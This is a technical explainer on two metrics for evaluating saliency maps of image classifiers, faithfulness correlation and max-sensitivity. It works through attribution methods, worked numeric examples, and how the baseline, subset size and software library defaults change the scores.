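# Faithfulness correlation and max-sensitivity: two metrics for saliency maps of image classifiers

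## What a saliency map claims, and why it needs measuring

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a classifier's output. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image, and use it to debug a neural network or look for biases it learned in training. Many methods produce such maps, and they often give different maps for the same image. Two metrics for evaluating these maps are faithfulness correlation, which measures how well the scores track changes in the classifier's output when pixels are removed, and max-sensitivity, which measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

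An image classifier takes an image $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ pixels and returns one score for each class it can recognise. The raw scores are called logits, and a final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The class score $S(x)$ is the logit or probability of the class the user wants explained. A saliency map, also called an attribution, assigns a number $\phi_i$ to every pixel $i$, or sometimes to every region. A saliency method is any procedure for making such a map.

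### How the common methods make their maps

The simplest method, the gradient, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, $\partial S / \partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value.

Both run into trouble where the score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, work through a model with a single input, $S(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising the input from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 0 to about 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so both methods report that the model's only input hardly matters. Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids the problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline $b$ (a stand-in for "nothing there",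 often a black image) to the real image:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

On the one-input model this gives 0.993, which is the whole change. On any differentiable model, the values for all pixels add up to $S(x) - S(b)$, a property called completeness.

Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient calculation itself. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. When the gradient passes back through a ReLU unit, Guided Backpropagation sets it to zero if it is negative or if the unit output zero for this image. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) notes that dropping the negative signals can make a map less noisy and easier to look at. SmoothGrad makes a cleaner map by adding random noise to many copies of the image, making a map for each copy with any other method,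 and averaging the maps. Grad-CAM uses the output of a late layer of a convolutional network, a set of coarse grids that each record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together, keeps the positive part and stretches the result to the size of the image. Because the grids are coarse, the map can show regions but not single pixels.

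The remaining methods need no gradients. Occlusion slides a grey patch over the image and records how much the class score drops at each position. The map depends heavily on the patch size. In one example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), it focused on the main subject of the photograph only with the larger patches. LIME hides random combinations of image parts, records the score each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples that are closer to the original. The model's coefficients form the map. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds pixels or regions to the image one at a time in random order and assigns each the average change in score from adding it. An exact calculation takes $2^d$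 evaluations, so in practice SHAP relies on sampling.

### Rates of change and contributions

The gradient and gradient times input differ by one multiplication, but they measure different things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, which is the right quantity for deciding where to put the next dollar. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. Gradient times input gives exactly those two figures, so it ranks the investments in the opposite order from the gradient.

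A gradient map shows rates of change, while a gradient-times-input map shows contributions, as do Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP. Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds "local" and "global" attributions, although both describe a single image.

A test that removes pixels favours maps of contributions over maps of rates of change. Removing a pixel means replacing its value $x_i$ with a baseline value $b_i$, which in a linear classifier with weights $w_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. With a black (zero) baseline, the drop is $w_i x_i$, which is exactly gradient times input, whereas the gradient map holds only $w_i$. If a pixel is already black and has a large weight, its gradient is large because brightening it would change the score a lot, but replacing it with black changes nothing. A gradient map that does badly on such a test may therefore still be an accurate map of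 rates of change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, argue for comparing the two kinds separately for this reason. A rate-of-change map has to be multiplied by the input, or by the difference between the input and the baseline, before it estimates any change in the class score.

Deep networks are not linear, so even gradient times input only approximates the drop. Multiplying by the input also copies some of the photograph into the map, and Ancona and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much of the resulting sharpness comes from the original image.

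### No answer key

We can grade a classifier by comparing its outputs with human-written labels, but saliency maps have no such labels. A correct map would have to describe the network's calculation, which rarely splits into one share per pixel. Suppose the score is the product of two pixels, $S = x_1 x_2$, and both pixels equal 1. Blacking out either pixel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion credits each with 1, for a total of 2, although the score can only fall by 1. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives each pixel one half. If the first pixel is already 1 in the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the second. Sarpong and Commey use the two Integrated Gradients results to show that maps can disagree without either being wrong, since each baseline makes a different comparison.

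Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the values in a map add up to the true change in score for every set of removed pixels only if the model behaves linearly. Their result applies to the contribution methods they study, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one-pixel occlusion. These methods give each pixel one number, which cannot represent interactions between pixels. Explanation methods also often disagree with each other in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (a rank correlation compares only the order in which two methods place the features).

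A second difficulty is that a mistake by the model and a mistake by the map can look alike. Suppose a map for a photograph of a boat highlights the water. The classifier may have learned to recognise boats by the water around them, in which case the map correctly shows a flaw in the model, or the classifier may look at the hull, in which case the map is wrong. We cannot tell which is true from a human outline of the boat, because it shows only where the boat is. Sarpong and Commey distinguish plausibility, which is agreement with human annotation, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the model's behaviour, and a map can have either without the other.

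### Why a plausible map is weak evidence

Viewers tend to prefer maps that match their expectations, and Ancona and colleagues give a case where this preference misleads. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made two maps for an image of a zero. Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle, which looks sensible because a zero has no strokes there. Its map was also tidier than the scattered one from occlusion. They then blacked out pixels one at a time in each map's ranked order. At first, the output changed faster when they followed the occlusion map. Integrated Gradients had the larger effect only after about 20 removals, probably because it captures the joint effect of many pixels that each matter little alone. The tidier map was worse at finding the few pixels that mattered most individually, and viewers could not have discovered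 this by looking at the maps.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for Inception v3, a network for classifying photographs, with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines and has no access to the network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the filter's output. The paper then replaced the network's learned weights with random ones in stages, starting from the output layer, and made the maps again after each stage. A map that explains the network ought to change as the network loses what it has learned. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same at every stage.

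Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The shape of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, probably because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird whatever the weights are. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and a rank correlation that took account of sign dropped to zero almost immediately. Someone looking at the heatmaps would have missed this change.

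In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. The network passed 95 per cent accuracy on its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation maps from this network still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Researchers continue to run the weight-randomisation check on new designs, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The check is good at catching methods that ignore the model, but passing it is not enough, because a map can depend on the weights and still give the wrong pixels the largest values.

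### What one can measure instead

We can query both the classifier and the saliency method as often as we like. This lets us test, without a ground-truth map, whether the saliency map tracks what the model responds to and whether it stays stable when the image barely changes.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turn these questions into criteria to help practitioners choose among the many available methods. They want high faithfulness because it shows that an explanation captures which features the model uses to produce its output. Setting a group of features to baseline values should change the output in proportion to the sum of the group's attributions, and they measure how closely this holds with a Pearson correlation.

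Pearson correlation measures how closely paired numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 if they have no straight-line relation. For example, if someone removes four different sets of pixels from an image, the saliency values in the sets might add up to 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the class score drops by 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25. Bigger sums mostly go with bigger drops, and the correlation is about 0.76. The calculation subtracts each list's average and divides out its scale, so multiplying every saliency value by a hundred would not change the correlation. A map can therefore have a high correlation even if its values are far from the actual size of every effect.

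The case for low sensitivity is that nearby inputs with similar model outputs should have similar explanations. Bhatt and colleagues take this from the philosophy of science, where some authors hold that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the thing it explains. Yeh and colleagues add that a map that changes with minor variations in the image can make people distrust it, and may also be easier for an attacker to manipulate. The argument is weaker where small changes to the image sharply change the classifier's output, since an accurate map may then have to change as well.

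Bhatt and colleagues have a third criterion, low complexity, which favours maps that concentrate attribution on a few features, because people cannot take in much at once.

Neither of the two main criteria is safe to use alone. As Yeh and colleagues observe, a method that returned the same value for every pixel of every image would achieve a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. If every trial removed the same number of pixels, the method's faithfulness correlation would be undefined, because the summed saliency would be the same in every trial and correlation requires values that vary.

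## How faithfulness correlation is computed

Faithfulness correlation began as a way to measure how far a map is from satisfying Sensitivity-n, a condition that almost no map can meet. Ancona and colleagues gave the condition its name, and it is unrelated to max-sensitivity. A map satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ pixels, the saliency values in the set add up to exactly the drop in class score when those pixels are set to zero. If $n$ is the number of pixels in the whole image, the condition is the same as completeness. One-pixel occlusion always satisfies the condition for $n = 1$ because its saliency values are the measured drops.

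None of the methods Ancona and colleagues studied can meet the condition for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, so they measured how closely the two quantities correlate instead. For each image and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ pixels, recorded the summed saliency and the drop for each set, and computed the Pearson correlation between the two. They varied $n$ from 1 to about 80 per cent of the pixels and averaged the correlations over a thousand samples from each dataset, which gave each saliency method a curve rather than a single score.

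### Infidelity replaces correlation with squared error

Yeh and colleagues kept the comparison between predicted and actual changes but altered two parts of it. They wanted to allow other changes to the image besides setting pixels to zero, and they replaced the correlation, which they found harder to optimise, with a mean squared error. The result is infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (S(x) - S(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

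Here $I$ is a random list of amounts to subtract from the pixels. The term $I^\top\phi$ multiplies each map value by the amount subtracted from that pixel and adds up the products, giving the map's predicted drop in class score. The term $S(x) - S(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity averages the squared difference between the two drops over many draws of $I$, so lower values are better and zero is a perfect score.

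The user chooses how to draw the perturbation $I$. It can replace the whole image with a baseline, replace only a random subset of pixels, or use a baseline with noise added. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues removed random squares, because removing scattered single pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

The formula multiplies the map by the size of the change, so it is meant for maps of rates of change, such as the gradient. A map of contributions already includes that multiplication. For such a map, $I$ is instead set to 1 for each removed pixel and 0 for the others, so $I^\top\phi$ is the sum of the removed pixels' saliency values, as in Sensitivity-n. The documentation of Captum, a library of explanation methods, recommends this version for contribution maps and describes it as an approximation to Sensitivity-n.

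Squared error has the advantage that one can solve for the best possible map. Yeh and colleagues derive it, and their result is equivalent to

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(S(x) - S(x-I))\big]$$

whenever the inverse exists. This is the standard formula for a least-squares regression of the drops on the changes that caused them. The winning map depends on how the user draws $I$. If $I$ is a tiny change to one pixel at a time, the best map approaches the gradient. If $I$ sets one pixel at a time to zero, the best map, once multiplied by the image, is one-pixel occlusion. A particular weighting of random subsets leads in the same way to Shapley values. A low infidelity therefore has meaning only alongside the kind of change that produced it.

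### The definition and the procedure

Bhatt and colleagues credit Yeh and colleagues with defining faithfulness, but the formula they give as their Definition 3 goes back to correlation. For a fixed subset size $n$,

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{A:\,|A| = n}\left(\sum_{i \in A} \phi_i,\;\; S(x) - S(x_{A \to b})\right)$$

where $A$ is a set of $n$ pixels and $x_{A \to b}$ is the image with the pixels in $A$ set to their baseline values. With a zero baseline this is one point on the curve of Ancona and colleagues. Bhatt and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open, and mention the mean of the training data and values from a generative model as options.

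To compute the score for one image:

1. Make the saliency map and record the class score $S(x)$.
2. Draw $n$ different pixels at random, with every set of $n$ pixels equally likely.
3. Add up the saliency values of those pixels.
4. Replace the pixels with their baseline values, leave the rest of the image alone, and run the classifier on the result.
5. Subtract the new class score from $S(x)$ and record this drop beside the sum from step 3. The class stays the same throughout, even if the classifier now prefers another one.
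6. Go back to the original image and repeat steps 2 to 5, often 100 times. Then compute the Pearson correlation between the recorded sums and the recorded drops.

The procedure needs one saliency map in total and one run of the classifier for each subset. Sampling is unavoidable for images because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and far more sets of any larger size one might use. Bhatt and colleagues warn that sampling may make the estimate inaccurate.

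They describe their experiments slightly differently from the definition, correlating the logits of the altered inputs with the average attribution in the subset, rather than the drops with the sum. For a single input, averaging doesn't change the correlation, because every sum is divided by the same $n$, and using the new logit instead of the drop only reverses the sign. But they also describe drawing a subset for each of at least 50 data points, which could mean that they correlated across data points instead of across subsets of one point. In that case the original score $S(x)$ would vary from pair to pair, and the result could differ from Definition 3. Their faithfulness results are all for tabular data, such as census records and hospital measurements, not images.

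### A four-pixel example

Take an image with four pixels, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, all equal to 1, and a classifier with class score $3a + 2b + c + 0d$. The baseline is 0 and the subset size is 2. There are only six such subsets, so we can use them all. The table gives each subset's drop in score and its summed saliency under four maps.

| Removed pixels | Drop | Map (3, 2, 1, 0) | Map (1, 1, 0, 0) | Map (2, 3, 1, 0) | Map (1, 1, 1, 1) |
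|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| $a, c$ | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $a, d$ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $b, c$ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| $b, d$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $c, d$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Faithfulness correlation** | | **1.00** | **0.89** | **0.80** | **undefined** |

The map (3, 2, 1, 0) lists the true contributions, so its sums equal the drops. The map (1, 1, 0, 0) only separates the two most important pixels from the rest but still scores 0.89.

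The calculation of the 0.80 for (2, 3, 1, 0) starts by subtracting the average, which is 3 for both the drops and the sums. The drops become 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and the sums become 2, 0, −1, 1, 0, −2. Multiplying the lists pair by pair and adding gives 8. The squares in each list add up to 10, so the correlation is $8 / \sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.80$. Despite this high score, the map gives its largest value to $b$ when the most important pixel is $a$, so someone who used it only to find the top pixel would get the wrong answer.

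The constant map has no faithfulness correlation because its sums never vary. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore require both the sums and the drops to have positive variance. If no removal changes the class score, the drops don't vary, and no map can have a faithfulness correlation for that image. For a related metric, the machine-learning framework MindSpore issues a warning when a map is uniform and sets the correlation to zero. This gives a map with no information the same score as one whose values vary but have no relation to the drops.

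### Subset size matters only when pixels interact

In the example, subsets of one or three pixels would give exactly the same scores as subsets of two because the classifier is additive. Removing a set of pixels lowers the class score by the sum of their separate contributions.

Let $c_i$ be the drop from removing pixel $i$ alone, and let $u_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ is in the random subset and 0 otherwise. The summed saliency is then $\sum_i \phi_i u_i$ and the drop is $\sum_i c_i u_i$. Each pixel enters the subset with probability $n/d$, so $u_i$ has variance $n(d-n)/d^2$. Two different pixels have a small negative covariance, $-n(d-n)/\big(d^2(d-1)\big)$, because one pixel in the subset leaves fewer places for the others. Multiplying out the two sums and collecting terms gives

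$$\operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_{i \in A}\phi_i,\ \sum_{i \in A} c_i\Big) = \frac{n(d-n)}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{d} (\phi_i - \bar\phi)(c_i - \bar c)$$

where the bars denote averages over all pixels. Replacing $c$ by $\phi$ in the formula gives the variance of the summed saliency, and replacing $\phi$ by $c$ gives the variance of the drop. All three have the same factor in front. Pearson correlation divides the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances, so the factor cancels and what remains is the ordinary correlation between the $\phi_i$ and the $c_i$ across pixels. It does not contain $n$.

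Ancona and colleagues found a nearly additive case in practice. In a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, each word contributed to the output almost independently of the others, so every method had the maximum correlation at almost every subset size.

In an image classifier, pixels do interact, and then the subset size can reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose the class score is $4\max(a, b) + 2c$, again with four pixels equal to 1. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 4. One-pixel occlusion gives the map (0, 0, 2, 0), and Shapley values, which split those 4 points between $a$ and $b$, give (2, 2, 2, 0). With subsets of one pixel, the occlusion map scores 1.00 and the Shapley map 0.33. With subsets of two, the same maps score 0.24 and 0.73. The larger subsets sometimes remove both $a$ and $b$, which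 lowers the class score by 4, but the occlusion map's values for those two pixels sum to 0.

Ancona and colleagues found the same tendency in trained networks, where the correlation for one-pixel occlusion fell steadily as the subsets grew. A faithfulness correlation reported without its subset size is therefore incomplete, unless the model is known to be close to additive.

### Scale, offset and sign

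Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the offset of a map or on its scale. Adding 10 to every pixel's saliency adds the same amount, $10n$, to every sum, so the correlation doesn't change. In the first example, the map (13, 12, 11, 10) has a perfect score even though it gives a value of 10 to a pixel that has no effect on the classifier, and its values add up to 46 when the class score is 6. Faithfulness correlation can therefore support claims about which pixels matter more and about the relative gaps between them, but not about how many points of class score a pixel is worth or whether it matters at all.

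Unlike faithfulness correlation, infidelity takes scale and offset into account. The next table compares the two metrics on the first example, using the same six subsets. All the pixels equal 1 and the baseline is 0, so a rate of change equals a contribution and the two forms of infidelity agree.

| Map | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
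| (13, 12, 11, 10) | 1.00 | 400 |
| (30, 20, 10, 0) | 1.00 | 864 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 4.67 |
| (2, 3, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | undefined | 1.67 |
| (−3, −2, −1, 0) | −1.00 | 42.67 |

The metrics disagree about (1, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 1, 0). Some algebra shows why. Write $U$ for the summed saliency, $V$ for the drop, $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ for their standard deviations and $r$ for their correlation. Then

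$$\mathbb{E}[(U - V)^2] = (\bar U - \bar V)^2 + (\sigma_U - \sigma_V)^2 + 2\sigma_U\sigma_V(1 - r)$$

The first term is the gap between the averages, the second is the gap between the spreads, and only the third contains the correlation. For (1, 1, 0, 0) the terms are 4.00, 0.51 and 0.16, so most of its infidelity comes from values that are too small overall. Multiplying the map by 2.75 cuts its infidelity to 0.58, below the 0.67 for (2, 3, 1, 0). A constant map with a well-chosen value also has lower infidelity than the unscaled (1, 1, 0, 0), even though it gives every pixel the same importance.

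Whether a metric should penalise a map for having the wrong units depends on what the map is for. If people will view the map as a heatmap, its colours will be rescaled anyway, so the penalty serves little purpose. But a map whose values are ten times too large would mislead someone who wants to read off the effect of removing a region, even if its correlation is 1.

Both metrics penalize a wrong sign. Some pixels count against a class, and removing them raises its score. Suppose pixel $d$ in the first example has a weight of −2 instead of 0. The correct map is then (3, 2, 1, −2), with a correlation of 1. Taking absolute values, as people often do before displaying a gradient map, gives (3, 2, 1, 2), and the correlation falls to 0.38. The altered map still shows correctly how strongly each pixel affects the score, but it implies that removing $d$ lowers the score, when it actually raises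 it. Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison because absolute values cannot separate positive from negative evidence.

### How much of a score is chance

With random subsets, a map unrelated to the classifier will rarely score exactly zero. If the sums and the drops are each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation is the average of the products of the pairs. When the two lists are unrelated, each product has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of $m$ such products has a variance of about $1/m$, so the score typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ (its standard deviation), or 0.1 for 100 subsets.

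About two-thirds of such scores will fall between −0.1 and 0.1, and about 95 per cent between −0.2 and 0.2. The difference between the scores of two unrelated maps on one image has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a lead of 0.1 is no evidence that one method is better. Halving the error takes four times as many subsets, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000. The error is smaller when the true correlation is strong. For roughly bell-shaped data it is about $(1 - r^2)/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.02 for a true correlation of 0.9 and 100 subsets.

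Averaging over images also reduces the noise. If the true correlation is zero on every image, the average of 20 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the average of a thousand, the number Ancona and colleagues used, has a standard deviation of about 0.003. The metric is therefore much better suited to comparing methods over a dataset than to judging one map.

A tutorial from Quantus, an open-source library of metrics for explanations, computes faithfulness correlation for Integrated Gradients maps of ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 100 subsets per image and a black baseline. The 20 scores it prints range from −0.22 to 0.22, with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, almost exactly what chance would produce if the true correlation were zero. Seen alone, the highest score would look like weak evidence of faithfulness. The result does not show that Integrated Gradients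 is unfaithful in general, because each subset contained only 224 of the 50,176 pixels, and replacing so few with black may barely change the class score.

### What the software libraries compute

The current documentation of Quantus gives these defaults for faithfulness correlation:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Random subsets per image | 100 |
| Subset size | 224 |
| Baseline | black |
| Absolute values of the map | no |
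| Normalise the map first | yes |
| Return one aggregate score | yes |

The default subset size of 224 is 0.45 per cent of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image but more than a quarter of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, so users who keep the default for both are running quite different tests. The aggregate setting also hides how much scores vary between images. The tutorial switched it off and could therefore print separate scores.

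Quantus warns that normalising a map or taking its absolute values may distort the result. Faithfulness correlation is a Pearson correlation, so dividing the whole map by one positive number cannot change it, but taking absolute values can change it a great deal. For infidelity, where scale matters, Quantus leaves normalisation off by default. It also uses only 10 random perturbations for infidelity, so those scores may be noisy too. Quantus offers the measure of Ancona and colleagues separately, as SensitivityN, with subsets of up to 80 per cent of the features.

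The Xplique library has a metric called μFidelity, which is defined the same way as faithfulness correlation. Its documentation page, DEEL's *MuFidelity*, quotes Bhatt and colleagues and gives their formula, with a fixed subset size and a correlation between summed attributions and drops. Xplique's *API* lists it among the fidelity metrics, next to deletion and insertion.

However, the formula on the μFidelity page uses "Corr" without specifying the type of correlation, which can matter. In the first example, the map (100, 10, 1, 0) puts the pixels in the right order but greatly exaggerates the gaps between them. Its Pearson correlation is 0.82, while a rank correlation over the same six subsets is 0.99. Anyone comparing numbers from two libraries should check which coefficient each uses.

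Metrics with the same name can also be computed differently. The OpenXAI Project documents a version of MuFidelity that adds random noise to the image before masking any pixels, and uses 150 perturbations by default. Part of each drop in the model's output then comes from the noise, including noise on pixels outside the removed subset, so the result is not the faithfulness correlation of Definition 3.

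## Choices that change a map's faithfulness correlation

Even with the same library and formula, users must choose what replaces the removed pixels, how many to remove at once and in what pattern, which classifier output to record, and whether to keep the signs of the map's values. Any of these choices can change the score for the same map and classifier.

### The baseline

Blacking out a black pixel changes nothing, so the metric can detect a dark feature only with a lighter baseline. The table uses an additive classifier that detects a dark spot at pixel $a$, with class score $-4a + 2b + c + 0d$, and an image with $a = 0$, $b = c = 1$ and $d = 0.5$. It gives the drop in class score from removing each pixel alone and the faithfulness correlation of two maps. For an additive classifier, this correlation is the same at every subset size.

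| Baseline | Drops for $a, b, c, d$ | Gradient times input (0, 2, 1, 0) | Gradient (−4, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Grey (0.5) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0 | −0.05 | −0.69 |
| White (1) | 4, 0, 0, 0 | −0.52 | −0.95 |

Gradient times input scores perfectly in the first row and badly in the others because it compares the image with black. The gradient scores badly with the lighter baselines because its value of −4 for $a$ is a rate of change, but the metric treats it as a prediction that removing $a$ will raise the score.

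Using the same baseline for the saliency method and the metric avoids some of this mismatch, but favours methods that use a baseline. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) ran Integrated Gradients on nine tabular datasets with the training mean as its baseline. They then set one feature at a time to that mean and computed the rank correlation between the changes in prediction and the average size of the attributions. Integrated Gradients came first or tied for first on every dataset, with scores from 0.95 to 1.00, while the other two methods scored as low as 0.76. They describe this result as expected, because Integrated Gradients is built to account for the change in prediction from baseline to input.

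The colour of a zero baseline depends on how the images were preprocessed, so it isn't always black. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before passing the image to the network, which makes zero the average colour. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) rescales its images to run from −1 to 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. A paper that reports only a "zero baseline" therefore doesn't specify what colour replaced the removed pixels.

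Bhatt and colleagues made some early measurements of the baseline's effect by scoring six methods with a baseline of zero and again with the average of each feature. The table shows their results for a network that predicts sepsis from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network.

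| Method | Subsets of 10, zero | Subsets of 10, mean | Subsets of 20, zero | Subsets of 20, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

With subsets of 20, the gradient has the lowest score of the six methods when the baseline is zero (0.28) and the highest when it is the mean (0.63), so the baseline can change which method someone would pick. The baseline had much less effect on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, where no score changed by more than 0.04.

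The MIMIC figures are probably noisy. SHAP and Shapley sampling approximate the same kind of quantity, yet they differ by 0.28 in the first column. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so it is hard to say which of the smaller gaps are real. The scores show that the baseline can reverse a ranking, but they are all for tabular data, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens for photographs.

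### Subset size

Changing the subset size moved some of the MIMIC scores just as far. With a zero baseline, increasing the subset size from 10 to 20 lowered DeepLIFT's score from 0.84 to 0.43 and moved it from first place to third, while Integrated Gradients' score hardly changed. Bhatt and colleagues say that faithfulness rises with subset size until the subset is large enough to hold all the informative features. Their MIMIC results fit this only loosely, since three methods' scores rose and three fell with a zero baseline.

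According to the paper, the MIMIC data have seventeen features, which is too few for a subset of 20 different features. The network may have had more inputs than that description suggests, or the sampling may have allowed repeats. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the two columns for subsets of 20 are weak evidence about subset size.

For images, the drops can vary too little when the subsets are very small or very large. The earlier formula for an additive classifier makes the variance of the drop proportional to $n(d-n)$, which is greatest when half the pixels are removed. At the Quantus default of 224 pixels out of 50,176, the standard deviation of the drop is only about 13 per cent of its value at one half. Any other source of variation in the class score is then much more likely to obscure the differences that the metric needs. With very large subsets, a real classifier may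 no longer recognise the object at all. Once the class score is as low as it can go, it hardly matters which pixels are removed, so the drops stop varying.

### Single pixels or patches

Removing scattered pixels loses little information because their neighbours, which usually have similar values, remain. In a 224-by-224 image with 224 scattered pixels removed, more than 96 per cent of the removed pixels still have all their immediate neighbours. The classifier may be reacting to the odd-coloured dots left in their place rather than to the lost information.

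Even without this redundancy, removing a block of pixels has a larger effect than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Suppose that each pixel contributes separately to the score and that neighbours contribute about equally. With $n$ scattered pixels, high and low contributions partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the drop in score grows as $\sqrt{n}$. In a block, the contributions are all high or all low, so the standard deviation grows as $n$. For a 15-by-15 block, which has 225 pixels, the standard deviation is therefore about 15 times as large as for 225 scattered pixels.

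Scattered removal affects coarse maps most. For an image of this size, Grad-CAM on a ResNet typically starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels. A random set of 224 pixels includes four or five from each cell on average. Every trial therefore removes a thin sample of the whole image, and the summed saliency varies only because some cells lose a few more pixels than others by chance. Two Grad-CAM maps that highlight different objects can both have a faithfulness correlation near zero.

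Caicedo and colleagues ran into this problem with class activation maps, which include Grad-CAM. All the methods they tested scored near zero on pixel-level faithfulness correlation, so they moved those results to their supplement and used region deletion instead. They divided each map into patches, 32 pixels wide for images of at least 224 pixels, and ranked the patches by average saliency. They then masked the patches in ten steps, from most to least salient, and computed the area under the curve of the drop in class probability, where higher is better. On 200 images for each combination of network and dataset, region deletion separated the methods slightly. Grad-CAM averaged 0.614 over twelve combinations, and the weakest of the four methods, Eigen-CAM, averaged 0.582.

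The change does not isolate the effect of patch size, because region deletion also replaces the correlation with a test of how the map ranks the patches. Satkiewicz and colleagues kept faithfulness correlation but replaced the random sets of pixels with patches, reasoning that the default procedure treats pixels as independent variables, while patches match the scale of object parts. They used grey as the baseline, took absolute saliency values, and ran the test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks.

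Integrated Gradients averaged 0.24 for ResNet-50 under this protocol, compared with −0.02 in the Quantus tutorial, which removed scattered pixels. The difference is in the expected direction, but the network, the baseline and the treatment of signs also differed, so it can't be attributed to the patches alone. Satkiewicz and colleagues warn that any way of choosing perturbations introduces its own bias, and they claim faithfulness only under their own protocol.

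If the metric always removes whole patches from a fixed grid, it can't test details smaller than a patch. Shuffling the saliency values inside a patch leaves every sum unchanged, so the score stays the same. For example, if a gradient map highlights individual whiskers within a patch, the score doesn't depend on whether it locates them correctly. The patches should therefore be about as fine as the details the user wants to draw conclusions about.

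### Logit or probability

The softmax squeezes large logits into probabilities close to 1. So when a classifier is very confident, removing important evidence may lower the logit a lot but barely change the probability.

We can see this effect in the earlier example, where the class score was $3a + 2b + c$ and the map (3, 2, 1, 0) had a correlation of 1. If this class score is a logit and the only rival class always has a logit of 0, the original image has a class probability of 0.998. Removing $c$ and $d$ lowers the logit by 1 and the probability by 0.004, while removing $a$ and $b$ lowers the logit by 5 and the probability by 0.27. The second drop is five times the first in logits but more than sixty times in probability. The map's correlation therefore falls to 0.90 when we use probabilities, even though the map still gives each pixel's exact contribution to the logit.

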